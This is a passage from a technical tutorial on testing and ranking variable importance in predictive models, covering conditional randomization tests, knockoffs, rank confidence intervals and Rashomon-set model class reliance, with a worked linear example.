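Testing becomes possible without any assumption about the outcome if the analyst knows the distribution of Xj given the other predictors. Candès and colleagues used this in the *conditional randomization test*:

1. Compute any importance score for Xj with any algorithm.
2. Replace the column Xj with a random draw from its distribution given the other predictors, ignoring the outcome, and compute the score again.
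3. Repeat step 2, say, 999 times. The p-value is the share of the 1,000 scores, including the original, that are at least as high as the original.

For X2, each replacement value would be 0.9 X1 plus normal noise with variance 0.19. If X2 carries no further information about the outcome, the real column is one more draw, and its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000. The p-value is therefore valid at any sample size, no matter how bad the algorithm is. However, if computing the score requires training, the test needs 1,000 fits for every predictor.

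*Knockoffs*, also from Candès and colleagues, need only one artificial copy of each predictor. Swapping any of the predictors with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged. The analyst fits one model to the originals and the knockoffs together and subtracts each knockoff's score from the original's. For an irrelevant predictor, the difference is equally likely to be positive or negative. The sign of the difference is therefore weak evidence about a single predictor, but the signs become useful when there are many predictors.

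*Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Watson and Wright, 2019) turns the same idea into a test for a single predictor or group, called the *conditional predictive impact*. The analyst fits the model once, to the original predictors, then replaces Xj with its knockoff in the test rows and records how much each row's loss rises. If Xj carries no further information and the knockoffs are constructed correctly, the original and the copy are interchangeable, so the rises are symmetric around zero and a paired test applies. The method works with any algorithm and any loss. Burk and colleagues include it in their package, along with a version for data that mix numbers and categories.

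Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023), in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, warn that even a fairly small error in the knockoffs' distribution can lead to large errors in the results.

### The t-test on permutation importance

Many analysts use a simpler test. They divide the permutation importance of Xj on the test rows by its standard error and read a p-value from the normal curve. Chamma and colleagues show why this produces false positives when predictors are correlated. For an irrelevant predictor in a linear model, the score doesn't approach zero as the test rows increase. It approaches

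2 × (weight on Xj) × (covariance of Xj with the error in the rest of the model)

In the model 0.6 X1 + 0.4 X2 + 0.6 X3, the weight on X2 is 0.4 and the weight on X1 is 0.4 too low. The covariance is therefore 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Twice the weight on X2 times this covariance is 2 × 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.288, which is the permutation importance of X2 computed earlier.

Ordinary regressions make smaller errors, but the test still fails. Suppose the analyst fits a linear regression to 500 rows of the running example and tests X2 on another 500. By a large-sample calculation, X2 is significant at the 5% level in about 44% of samples, and in about 86% with unlimited test rows. As with the boosted trees that used X2 slightly, the result is true of the fitted model but not of the population.

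Chamma and colleagues found the same failure with deep neural networks. They simulated 300 rows with 100 predictors in ten blocks and raised the correlation within blocks from 0 to 0.8. As the correlation rose, the false positive rate of the ordinary permutation test climbed above the 5% target, while that of a conditional version stayed on target. With the correlation at 0.8, only the conditional test kept to 5% across five kinds of equation and samples of 100 to 1,000 rows. The two methods ranked relevant predictors above irrelevant ones about equally well, so a sensible ranking doesn't show that the p-values are right.

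They also predicted age, mood and habits for 8,357 volunteers in the UK Biobank, a large health study. For age, the ordinary test found 66 brain measurements important, but the conditional test did not confirm 16 of them. Nobody knows which of the 16 were false positives. In a simulation that used the real Biobank predictors with an artificial outcome, both tests kept the false positive rate to 5%, probably because most of those predictors were only weakly correlated.

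### Two chances to be right

In the conditional version, the analyst predicts Xj from the other predictors and shuffles only the prediction errors. This requires a model of Xj, which may be wrong. Reyero Lobo and colleagues show that the method is more robust to such mistakes than leave-out importance is.

Suppose a fitted model gives X1 the weight w and X2 the weight b, and the analyst predicts X2 as a × X1, where the correct slope is 0.9. The expected conditional importance of X2 is then

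2b × (0.9 − a) × (1 − w − ab)

This is zero if the fitted model ignores X2 (b = 0) or if the model of X2 is right (a = 0.9). For the fitted model 0.6 X1 + 0.4 X2 + 0.6 X3, a slope a of 0.9 gives exactly 0, and a slope of 0.8 gives 0.006. Ordinary shuffling is equivalent to using a slope of 0, which gives 0.288.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues call this *double robustness* and prove a general version of it. An irrelevant predictor gets a score near zero if either of the two models is right. When both are nearly right, their errors multiply together, which makes the bias small. If the analyst fits each model to 500 rows in the running example, the average bias for X2 is about 0.000008, compared with about −0.002 for leave-out importance. Because the bias is so small, Reyero Lobo and colleagues can widen the interval by much less than c/√n.

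Their way of sampling replacement values also assumes that the part of Xj the other predictors can't predict is independent of them. This holds for normally distributed predictors but fails if, for example, a blood measurement varies more in older patients. They argue that the risk is acceptable because relationships among predictors are often simpler than the relationship with the outcome. Data without outcomes, which are often cheaper, can also help estimate the relationships among predictors.

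They also propose a Wilcoxon test, which uses the ranks of the rises in loss and needs no normal approximation. Its false positive rate is at most the chosen level plus the total variation distance between the true and estimated distributions of Xj. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under the two distributions. The limit can be weak because the distance covers all the test rows together. If the analyst estimates the slope for X2 from 500 rows and misses by one standard error, the limit for 500 test rows is about 43% instead of 5%. With 50,000 rows to estimate the slope, it is about 9%. The actual false positive rate can be much lower than the limit, as it was in the simulations.

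On a breast cancer data set, Reyero Lobo and colleagues added an artificial predictor that was correlated with the real ones but carried no further information. The Wilcoxon test detected relevant predictors while controlling false positives on the artificial one. Widening the interval, even by an amount that shrinks like 1/n, left no predictor significant.

### Testing one fixed model

*AICO* (Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn, 2026) avoids both refitting and modelling the predictors by testing a different null hypothesis. It takes a trained model and *masks* one predictor on the test rows, replacing a continuous predictor with its training average or a yes-or-no predictor with its opposite. The null is that the median change in this model's loss is zero or negative, meaning that masking makes the prediction worse in at most half of cases.

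Under mild assumptions, the analyst only has to count the test rows where masking the variable raises the loss, because the coin-toss argument behind the median leave-out interval applies here too. With 500 test rows, a 5% test rejects the hypothesis of no importance if the loss rises in more than 268 of them. If it rises in exactly 268, the test rejects at random with a small probability, which makes the error rate exactly 5%. Giesecke and colleagues suggest reporting a short range for the p-value instead of deciding at random.

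The test is exact for any model and any sample size, but its null hypothesis is not the same as zero population importance. For the model 0.6 X1 + 0.4 X2 + 0.6 X3, masking X2 raises the loss in about 55% of rows, so the null is false. A test on 500 rows would reject it about 72% of the time, even though X2 adds nothing in the population. Like the median leave-out contrast, the median here can miss a predictor that matters only in a minority of rows.

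In their main simulation, Giesecke and colleagues trained neural networks on a million rows with 12 relevant and 7 irrelevant predictors. Over ten runs at the 5% level, AICO detected every relevant predictor and made no false discoveries in 70 opportunities. A leave-out test made 2 false discoveries, and two randomization tests made 4 and 5. A 5% error rate would produce 3.5 on average. The simulation doesn't cover cases like X2, because none of the irrelevant predictors was correlated with a relevant one.

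### Many variables at once

With 100 irrelevant predictors, a valid 5% test produces five false discoveries on average. The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of making at least one false discovery. The Bonferroni correction keeps it below 5% by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gave a threshold of 0.0038 for the 13 groups in the HIV analysis. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of false positives among the discoveries. Burk and colleagues recommend controlling the family-wise error rate in confirmatory studies, and consider controlling the false discovery rate often sufficient for exploration.

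The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is the standard way to control the false discovery rate. It sorts the m p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most k/m times the chosen rate, and rejects the hypotheses with the k smallest p-values. With 100 predictors and a rate of 10%, for example, 20 discoveries require the 20th smallest p-value to be at most 0.02. The procedure may not control the rate under some kinds of dependence between the tests. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version is valid under any dependence, but with 100 tests its thresholds are about one-fifth as large.

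Leave-out p-values are strongly dependent, as Wen, Ren and Zou (2026) point out in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Model-Agnostic Importance Measures*. Suppose the analyst scores the full model on one half of the rows and every reduced model on the other half. Removing an irrelevant predictor doesn't change the best possible model, so all the irrelevant predictors get almost the same importance estimate. If the second half happens to contain noisier outcomes, they all look important. Liu and Zheng (2026) also see the unknown dependence as a major obstacle in *Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling*. They do not try to control false discoveries, and instead select the predictors that an adaptive version of the minipatch method samples most often.

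Wen and colleagues keep the control but change the importance measure. They replace Xj with a constant, such as its average, and record the rise in the full model's loss. With the best function in the running example, this gives 1 for X1, 0 for X2 and 0.36 for X3. The method fits no reduced models, so five-fold cross-fitting needs five fits, however many predictors there are.

To break the dependence between the estimates, Wen and colleagues draw a new random split into halves for every predictor. The estimates for irrelevant predictors are then nearly uncorrelated and symmetric around zero, so about as many fall below −t as above t. If 40 estimates are above t and 4 are below −t, about 4 of the 40 are probably false discoveries, or 10%. The method finds the lowest t that keeps this estimated share within the chosen rate and selects the predictors whose estimates are above it. Knockoffs use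 the same counting rule. To recover some of the power lost by splitting, the method first multiplies each estimate by the model's average loss with Xj held constant, which is larger for relevant predictors.

Their guarantee holds in large samples and requires the fitted model to approach the best one fast enough. If it doesn't, no other condition can make up for it. For the model 0.6 X1 + 0.4 X2 + 0.6 X3, holding X2 constant raises the expected loss by 0.128, whereas the conditional version gives exactly 0. The choice between this method and knockoffs depends on whether the analyst trusts the prediction model or the model of the predictors more. Knockoffs also become unreliable when their assumptions fail. In the simulation by Giesecke and colleagues, several predictors were not normally distributed, and knockoffs that assumed they were made 21 false selections alongside 120 correct ones,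 an error rate of about 15% instead of the nominal 5%.

### Not significant and not important

A large p-value is weak evidence that a predictor is unimportant. The test with separate halves misses X1 in 39% of samples of 1,000 rows, although dropping X1 raises the expected loss by 19%.

To argue that a predictor is unimportant, an analyst needs an upper limit on its importance that is too small to matter. For X2 with 1,000 rows, the 95% upper limit would typically be about 0.15 with separate halves of the data, which is not far below the true importance of X1. It would be about 0.05 with the interval of Verdinelli and Wasserman. That interval is widened, which makes their test very insensitive to weak predictors, but its upper limit is still usable.

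A small p-value doesn't show that a predictor matters in practice either. With a million rows, even the test with separate halves would usually detect an importance of 0.01, which is less than half a percent of the outcome's variance. Williamson and colleagues therefore suggest choosing a threshold β in advance and testing whether the importance exceeds β instead of zero. They still score the two models on separate rows, because the null hypothesis includes an importance of zero.

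No choice of threshold helps if two predictors can replace each other. If X1 and X2 had a correlation of 0.999, the leave-out importance of X1 would fall to 0.002. Tests on 1,000 rows would probably find neither predictor significant, although dropping both would still double the expected loss. Chamma and colleagues attribute this to the definition of conditional importance rather than to any particular test, and suggest testing groups of variables together.

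## How sure can one be of the order of the variables?

A test of zero importance assesses one variable at a time, but a variable's rank depends on the importance of all of them. The rank is one plus the number of variables with higher importance, so an error in any other variable's score can change it. With 20 predictors there are 190 pairs, and the ranking is wrong if even one pair is in the wrong order.

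If ten variables have nearly equal importance, a tiny change in one variable's score can also move it from the top of the group to the bottom. Variables that are exactly tied have no single true rank, so *Confident Feature Ranking* gives them a *rank-set*, the range of places they share. For example, four variables tied for third all have the rank-set 3 to 6.

The top score also tends to be too high, because its variable came first partly through luck. Suppose 20 predictors are equally important and their estimates have independent errors of the same size. The highest estimate is 1.87 standard errors too high on average, and its usual 95% interval contains the true value in only about 60% of samples. The same thing happens in league tables. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) warns that resources may go to a hospital whose top rank is unstable.

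### Overlapping intervals do not settle a comparison

In the running example, X3 has a leave-out importance of 0.36 and X1 has 0.19, so the true difference is 0.17. Suppose the analyst knows the best prediction functions with and without each variable. The analyst estimates the difference by subtracting X1's loss contrast from X3's in every row and averaging the results. The two contrasts are uncorrelated here, so the variance of the difference in a single row is the sum of their variances, 1.70 + 0.83 = 2.53.

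With 100 rows, the standard error of the difference is √(2.53/100) = 0.159, almost as large as the difference. The wrong order appears in about 14% of samples, and in those samples X1's estimate averages 0.27 instead of 0.19. With about 340 rows, the expected difference reaches 1.96 standard errors, and a two-sided 5% test detects it half the time. Detecting it in 80% of samples requires about 690 rows.

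Analysts often check instead whether the two variables' intervals overlap. With 500 rows and estimates equal to the true values, the 95% intervals would be 0.11 to 0.27 for X1 and 0.25 to 0.47 for X3. These overlap, but the interval for the difference is 0.03 to 0.31, which excludes zero. The overlap check in effect takes the standard error of the difference to be the sum of the two standard errors, 0.041 + 0.058 = 0.099. The correct value is √(0.041² + 0.058²) = 0.071, because the two estimates seldom both err in the unfavourable direction. The separate intervals would not stop overlapping until about 650 rows.

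Correlation between the scores can make the overlap check far worse. Take the permutation importances of X1 and X2 in the fixed model 0.6 X1 + 0.4 X2 + 0.6 X3, with only 50 evaluation rows. The large-sample formula gives overlapping intervals of 0.32 to 1.22 for X1 and 0.04 to 0.54 for X2. But a row with an extreme X1 usually has an extreme X2 too and raises both scores, so the errors largely cancel in the difference. The paired interval for the difference is 0.21 to 0.75. An analyst who treated the two scores as independent would get −0.04 to 1.00 and conclude that the order was uncertain.

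### From pairwise tests to intervals for ranks

In *Confident Feature Ranking*, Bitya Neuhof and Yuval Benjamini combine paired comparisons into confidence intervals for the ranks:

1. Compute a score for every variable in every evaluation row, such as the rise in that row's loss after shuffling.
2. For each pair of variables, run two one-sided paired t-tests, one for each possible order. With p variables this makes p(p − 1) tests.
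3. Adjust the p-values so that the probability of even one false ordering is at most 5%. *Holm's method* multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first that fails. *Min-P* uses the bootstrap to learn how the tests depend on each other, which allows a smaller adjustment.
4. Count the significant results. A variable's best possible rank is one plus the number of variables significantly above it. Its worst possible rank is p minus the number significantly below it.
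5. For a *top-k set*, keep every variable whose best possible rank is k or better.

The intervals are *simultaneous*, meaning that in at least 95% of samples every interval contains its variable's true rank. An interval can miss only if the analyst has counted too many variables above or below the one in question. This requires at least one false ordering, and Step 3 limits the probability of that to 5%. The guarantee therefore still holds if the analyst picks out the most interesting variables afterwards. The top-k set also contains all the true top k variables with a probability of at least 95%, though it may contain more than k variables.

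In the running example with 100 rows and estimates that were exactly right, the smallest of the six p-values would be 0.003, for X3 above X2. Multiplied by six it is still below 0.05. The next, for X1 above X2, is 0.019, and multiplying by five takes it above 0.05. So the only established fact is that X3 beats X2:

| Rows | X3 | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 2–3 |
| 500 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

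With 100 rows, the top-1 set contains both X3 and X1. Comparing X2 with a second irrelevant variable would run into degeneracy again.

### Simulations and the bike data

Neuhof and Benjamini ran simulations with 486 combinations of sample size, number of variables, noise and correlation, using intervals meant to cover all the true ranks at once 90% of the time. A naive bootstrap, which ranks the variables in each bootstrap sample and reports the middle 90% of each variable's ranks, fell short of 90% coverage in some conditions. The pairwise procedure covered all the true ranks almost 100% of the time, so its intervals are wider than they need to be. When scores were correlated, its intervals were still shorter than those of ICRanks, an older method that assumes independent scores.

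The rank intervals can be wide. In one simulation with boosted trees, 50 predictors and 1,000 evaluation rows, the average interval spanned about 16 places. Half of the predictors had no effect on the outcome, so the model gave many of them tiny, nearly equal scores.

The procedure can also fail badly. In a simulation where a few rows had enormous scores, intervals with Holm's correction contained all the true ranks in 8% of samples with 100 rows and 1% of samples with 3,000. With Min-P, the figures were 63% and 14%. Neuhof and Benjamini recommend a robust test for such data. Like the median contrast, however, this test can miss a variable that matters greatly in only a few rows.

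Their main real example uses boosted trees that predict bike rentals, with the average absolute SHAP value as the score. Across 1,000 samples of 50 rows, the most common ranking appeared 69.4% of the time, and another that swapped working day and month appeared 29.1% of the time. For one sample of 50 rows, the 90% intervals were:

| Predictor | Score | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hour | 129.0 | 1 |
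| Year | 44.8 | 2 |
| Temperature | 33.8 | 3–4 |
| Working day | 29.0 | 3–5 |
| Month | 24.0 | 4–5 |
| Weather | 10.9 | 6 |
| Day | 5.7 | 7 |

Fifty rows are enough to determine four of the seven ranks, because the gaps in score around them are large. A second data set had 118 predictors. Of these, 31 had a score of exactly zero, and each of those got an interval covering all of the bottom 31 ranks. Removing unused predictors before ranking would reduce the number of tests and shorten the other intervals.

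### Testing only the winners

Correcting for every pair greatly reduces power. With 20 predictors, Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by 380. Most readers of a ranking care only about the top few places, so Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, test only whether the top-ranked variables belong at the top.

Their test allows for the fact that the winner won. Suppose the top two variables are really tied. Before anyone sees the data, the difference between their estimates is equally likely to be positive or negative. Once the analyst has labelled the higher one the winner, the difference can only be positive, so a lead of at least z standard errors is twice as likely as the usual one-sided p-value implies:

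p = 2 × (1 − Φ(z))

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The winner has to pass a test of this kind against every other variable, with a more general formula for variables below the runner-up. The overall p-value is the largest from these tests, usually the one against the runner-up. No correction for the number of variables is needed, because if some variable really is at least as important as the winner, the winner can be falsely declared most important only by passing the test against that variable, which happens at most 5% of the time.

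One version of the method verifies the *order* at the top. It tests the first-ranked variable against every variable below it, then does the same for the second, and so on until a test fails. Another version verifies the top-K *set*, for a K chosen in advance, by testing every member against every variable outside the set. In the running example with 100 rows and exact estimates, X3's lead over X1 has a p-value of 0.29, so first place is not verified. The top-two set is verified, because the p-values against X2 are 0.006 for X3 and 0.04 for X1. The procedure with Holm's correction could not establish that set from the same data.

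Goldwasser and Hooker tried their tests on neural networks for five data sets, using SHAP values for individual predictions. Software approximates these values from randomly drawn subsets of predictors, so they vary from run to run. The researchers ran the calculation 50 times for each of 30 cases per data set. The error rate stayed within the chosen limit in all 60 settings. At the 5% level, the highest error rate for any single case was 4%.

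On credit data with 20 predictors, the method tended to verify more places in the ranking than the pairwise procedure. But at the 5% level, it still could not verify even the top predictor for more than a quarter of the cases.

More random draws can fix this, but an analyst who keeps testing until the result is significant will make too many errors. One of their algorithms, StableSHAP, estimates how many draws an unclear pair needs, then throws away that pair's old draws and starts again. For equal sample sizes the estimate is

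n = (1.96 / difference)² × (sum of the two variances)

at the 5% level. The running example gives (1.96/0.17)² × 2.53, the same 340 as before. Another algorithm, SPRT-SHAP, keeps its old draws and uses a stricter test that stays valid under repeated looks. With up to 50,000 draws and a 10% error limit, it could not reliably verify the order of the top five predictors on any of the five data sets.

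The tests assume that the estimates are independent. This holds for SHAP estimates from separate draws, but generally not for scores computed on the same rows. In the fixed-model example above, the errors for X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.86. Goldwasser and Hooker found no excess errors with a version of SHAP whose estimates are mildly correlated. They also derived a test that allows for correlation, but it requires an assumption about the order of the true scores that they consider at least as worrying as assuming independence.

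### Which variation do the intervals include?

Both methods treat the scores as averages over units, and the choice of unit determines what the result means:

| Method and unit | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| *Confident Feature Ranking*, evaluation row | Evaluation rows | The trained model |
| *Confident Feature Ranking*, shuffle | Random shuffles | The model and the rows |
| *Confident Feature Ranking*, retrained model | Training rows | The evaluation rows |
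| Goldwasser and Hooker, random draw for SHAP | The SHAP approximation | The model and the case explained |
| Goldwasser and Hooker, evaluation row for leave-out importance | Evaluation rows | The trained models |

A SHAP ranking that passes the test in the fourth row could still change with new patients or a new training sample, as could a ranking based on repeated shuffles.

Neuhof and Benjamini illustrated the third row with data on whether criminal defendants reoffend. They retrained a random forest on different samples of 3,000 records and ranked the predictors by permutation importance. With only ten forests, the order was visibly uncertain. The t-test treats the forests as independent, but their training samples overlap because they were all drawn from the same 6,172 records. The Nadeau–Bengio correction addresses this problem.

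*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) shows how much the choice of unit can matter, using 15 language models instead of predictors. Each model answered 100 questions in each of 57 subjects, with 100 wordings of the prompt. The intervals separated the models clearly when every answer counted as a unit, but they overlapped when the unit was each subject's average, and three models could then each have ranked fourth. The average scores were identical in both analyses, but only the second gives information about how the models would rank on new subjects.

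Retraining a model can drastically reorder its predictors when there are many. *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (2025) ranked 351 biomolecules by SHAP value in repeated training runs. Even the biomolecules with the best average ranks ranged from the top 1% down towards the middle. Others usually ranked very low but occasionally near the top, so a researcher who trained the model only once might have followed up one of them. Giesecke and colleagues suggest averaging several networks to reduce the variation from random starting weights.

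### How well do rankings reproduce?

In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) measured how reliable such interpretations are on 25 public data sets, some of which they used for clustering and other tasks without an outcome. For the prediction tasks, they randomly split each data set 100 times into 70% training and 30% test rows. After each split, they retrained the models and ranked the predictors with methods including regression coefficients, permutation importance, Shapley values and several scores designed for neural networks.

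They compared the top ten predictors from different splits using *average overlap*. For each depth d from 1 to 10, this measure takes the share of the first d predictors that two lists have in common, then averages the ten shares. Disagreement near the top lowers the score more. For lists of three, swapping first and second place gives (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.67, while swapping second and third gives (1 + 0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.83.

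The rankings were often unstable, and noticeably less stable than the predictions. Logistic ridge regression scored 0.81 for stability on gene-expression data from tumours but only 0.22 on a set of DNA sequencing data. On the sequencing data, permutation importance with a random forest scored over 0.9, while every other method scored below 0.3. Averaged over the data sets, random forests' own scores and permutation importance with a random forest were the most stable, and Shapley values and the neural-network scores were the least stable. Different methods also ranked the variables differently on the same data, even when their models predicted about equally well.

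Within a data set, the more accurate methods generally did not give more stable rankings. Accuracy and stability were significantly related in only two data sets, and in one of those the relationship was due entirely to the neural networks, which did very badly on both. On the wine data, accuracy was only about 0.5 but stability was about 0.9 for most methods.

The wine result is less impressive than it looks, because those data have only 13 predictors. Two random orderings of p predictors have an expected overlap of d/p at depth d, which averages 5.5/p over the top ten. This average is 0.42 with 13 predictors and almost zero with thousands of genes. The scores are therefore easier to compare between methods on one data set than between data sets.

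The design also makes rankings look more stable than they would probably be across separate studies, because two random 70% samples share 70% of their rows. A stable ranking can still be wrong, since a method that overrates correlated predictors will do so in every split. Gan and colleagues therefore treat stability as a prerequisite for trusting a ranking and recommend reporting it alongside accuracy. Allen (2025) concluded "Interpret with caution!" in *Inference for Interpretable Machine Learning*, a talk that previewed the study and gave its scale as more than 30 data sets and 50 methods.

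### Reporting only the order that the data support

A *partial order* states which variables rank above which others and leaves the remaining pairs open. This is often the most that the data support. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) calls the order of two language models "resolved" if a simultaneous interval for their difference excludes zero, and "unresolved" otherwise. The same rule works equally well for variables.

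A partial order can contain more information than the rank intervals. In the bike data, the intervals for temperature (3–4) and month (4–5) overlap at fourth place, even though the pairwise tests established that temperature ranks above month. The tests could not separate working day from either, so the three predictors don't divide neatly into tiers. A single tier would hide the known order of temperature and month, and any split would imply an order for working day that the data don't support.

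In *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to explanations of single predictions. They keep the structure of a decision tree fixed and imagine adding a few records with unknown outcomes to its leaves. If a leaf has N records, n of them with the disease, m extra records could put its predicted probability anywhere from n/(N + m) to (n + m)/(N + m). Each predictor's SHAP value then has a range too.

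For one patient whom a tree classified as non-diabetic, with two extra records, importance ranged from 0.133 to 0.141 for glucose and from 0.122 to 0.135 for body mass index. These ranges overlap, so either variable could have been first. They were still the top two, because age came next at 0.053 to 0.073. For a second patient, glucose was clearly first, with a range of 0.334 to 0.365 and no other variable above 0.114.

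Zhu and colleagues point out that comparing separate ranges can also mislead here, because two predictors may reach their extremes under different placements of the extra records. They derive a range for the difference between two predictors, which could show that a group of predictors ranks above the rest even when the order within the group is unclear. Their experiments use the simpler check of whether the separate ranges overlap. The ranges show sensitivity to a chosen number of imaginary records and have no stated coverage. They tend to be wider where retraining changes the SHAP values more, with a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.92 for random forests but only 0.36 to 0.57 for single trees.

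For one model and one measure of importance, enough rows of data will show which of two variables is more important, unless they are exactly tied. More rows won't settle an order that changes with the measure, as the order of X1 and X3 does, or that differs between equally good models. A very large sample also reveals differences too small to matter, so Neuhof and Benjamini use an *indifference margin*, which does for pairs what the threshold β does for a single variable. The tests leave a pair unordered if the difference in importance is less than the margin, which might be two percentage points of accuracy. The analyst sets the margin in advance or chooses it on separate data.

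## What if several models predict equally well but rely on different variables?

When equally good models rank X1 and X3 differently, confidence intervals for one model's importance scores don't show this difference. Fisher and colleagues propose studying all the good models together.

They call this collection a *Rashomon set*, after the effect that Breiman named. It depends on a class of models (such as all linear models), a reference model that predicts well, and a tolerance ε:

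Rashomon set = all models f in the class with expected loss(f) ≤ expected loss(reference) + ε

The reference can be the best model in the class or a rule already in use, such as a hospital's flowchart for judging injuries. If the reference is worse than the best model, the set becomes larger. Many papers express ε as a percentage of the reference model's loss.

*Model class reliance* (MCR) is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance on a variable among models in the Rashomon set. It measures disagreement between models, so it would not shrink to a single value even with data on the whole population.

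If the upper end of the range is low, no good model in the class relies much on the variable, so an analyst can drop it with little loss of accuracy, whatever modelling decisions come later. If the lower end is high, every good model relies on the variable, so it is worth measuring carefully. If the range runs from nearly zero to a high value, some good models use the variable heavily and others barely use it.

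### Ranges in the running example

For a linear model with weights b1, b2 and b3, the loss above the best possible value of 1 is

excess loss = (b1 − 1)² + 1.8 (b1 − 1) b2 + b2² + (b3 − 0.6)²

Dong and Rudin (2020), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, give a general formula for the reliance of a linear model, measured as a difference in squared error. With the example's correlations, it becomes:

- reliance on X1 = 2 b1 (1 − 0.9 b2)
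- reliance on X2 = 1.8 b2 (1 − b1)
- reliance on X3 = 1.2 b3

Each range runs from the smallest to the largest reliance among weights whose excess loss is at most ε. The last column comes from shuffling X1 and X2 together, keeping each pair of values intact.

| Tolerance ε | X1 | X2 | X3 | X1 and X2 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.72 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 0.55 to 4.35 | −0.02 to 0.45 | 0.45 to 0.99 | 1.55 to 2.45 |
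| 0.19 | 0 to 7.41 | −0.09 to 1.71 | 0.20 to 1.24 | 1.13 to 2.87 |

X3 has a narrow range because no other predictor can replace it. Its weight can move at most √ε away from 0.6, which is 0.22 at the smaller tolerance of 0.05. Moving weight between X1 and X2 raises the expected loss much less. Shifting an amount t from one to the other adds only 0.2t², so the same tolerance allows t = 0.5. The models 0.5 X1 + 0.5 X2 + 0.6 X3 and 1.5 X1 − 0.5 X2 + 0.6 X3 both have an expected loss of 1.05, but the first has a reliance on X1 of 0.55 and the second has 4.35.

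At a tolerance of 0.19, the model 0.9 X2 + 0.6 X3 just qualifies, and it doesn't use X1 at all. X1 leads the permutation ranking of the best model, but X3 is the only single predictor that every good model uses at this tolerance. The lower end for X1 reaches zero at 0.19 because that is its leave-out importance, the increase in error when X1 is left out and the model is refitted. For X3, the lower end would reach zero at 0.36.

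Every good model needs at least one of X1 and X2, so an analyst cannot drop both, even though the range for each variable has a lower end at or below zero. The range for the pair never falls below 1.13. Even at the wider tolerance, every good linear model relies more on the pair than on X3.

The upper ends need more careful interpretation. In the model 1.5 X1 − 0.5 X2 + 0.6 X3, the first two terms partly cancel, so much of X1's upper end of 4.35 comes from shuffled combinations of X1 and X2 that almost never occur, the problem that Hooker and Mentch described. Fisher and colleagues also define a conditional range, which uses conditional permutation. At a tolerance of 0.05, the range for X1 shrinks from 0.55–4.35 to 0.19–0.57 under this version, while the range for X3 stays at 0.45–0.99. Analysts should check the conditional range before treating a high upper end as evidence of a variable's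 potential.

### Importance clouds

Dong and Rudin record each good model's reliance on all the predictors as a single point, because separate ranges do not show which values occur together in one model. The points form a *variable importance cloud*, with one dimension for each predictor. To make the cloud readable, they draw a two-dimensional projection for each pair of predictors. A downward slope in a projection suggests that the two predictors substitute for each other, since models that rely more on one rely less on the other. An upward slope suggests that a model relies heavily on one only when it also relies heavily on the other.

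In the running example, the projection for X1 and X2 has both slopes. These three models all have an expected loss of 1.05 or less:

| Model | Reliance on X1 | Reliance on X2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 X1 + 0.5 X2 + 0.6 X3 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| X1 + 0.6 X3 | 2 | 0 |
| 1.5 X1 − 0.5 X2 + 0.6 X3 | 4.35 | 0.45 |

From the first model to the second, reliance shifts from X2 to X1. From the second to the third, both scores rise because the weights increasingly cancel each other out. The two ranges alone would not have shown these changes.

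Dong and Rudin prove that when the predictors in a linear model are uncorrelated, the cloud is an ellipsoid whose axes line up with the predictors. Its surface shows how much more a model must rely on one predictor to keep the same loss when it relies less on another. When the predictors are correlated, the cloud bends, as it does here, and an ellipsoid only approximates it. The approximation is best when the tolerance is small or the correlations are weak. Rescaling a predictor, for example from grams to kilograms, changes its coefficient but not the cloud.

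### Orders on which every good model agrees

In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) propose reporting that one predictor is more important than another only if it is more important in every model in the Rashomon set. This produces a partial order, like those built from pairwise tests, but a pair is left unranked because its order differs between good models, not because the sample is too small.

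They apply the rule to explanations of single predictions, using SHAP values and a related method based on gradients. In their first example, x1 and x2 play the same role in both the true function and the case they explain. They trained five neural networks, all of which predicted well. x2 ranked above x1 in four of them and below it in the fifth, which had the second-lowest error. When they averaged the five explanations, x2 came first, and that placing scored 0.87 out of 1 on a standard measure of agreement, high enough to seem reliable. The consensus order places both x1 and x2 above x3 but does not rank them against each other, which matches the true function.

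The same rule can be applied to model reliance in the running example:

| Tolerance | What all good linear models agree on |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | X1 above X3, and X3 above X2 |
| 0.05 | X1 and X3 both above X2 |
| 0.19 | Nothing |

At a tolerance of 0.03, the range for X1 starts at 0.80 and the range for X3 goes up to 0.93. The ranges overlap, but every good model relies more on X1 than on X3. Lowering the reliance on X1 and raising the reliance on X3 both use up the tolerance, and no model can do enough of both to reverse the order without exceeding it. As with confidence intervals, comparing two separate ranges can miss an order that a direct comparison would establish.

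Laberge and colleagues make this direct comparison by searching for the good model that most favours the lower-ranked predictor. For additive models under squared error, the Rashomon set is an ellipsoid in the space of weights, and a formula gives the answer. In data on 1,446 house sales, they explained why the cheapest house, at $52,000, had such a low predicted price. Its lack of a garage clearly lowered the predicted price in the best model but raised it in some other good models, so the garage does not appear in their consensus order. The house's overall quality and small first floor were at the top of that order.

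Requiring unanimity is strict, because one unusual model can rule out a statement that holds for millions of others. But Laberge and colleagues prove that if the consensus ranks one variable above another, the two usual averaged rankings do too, provided that the models being averaged all belong to the Rashomon set.

### Finding the extreme models

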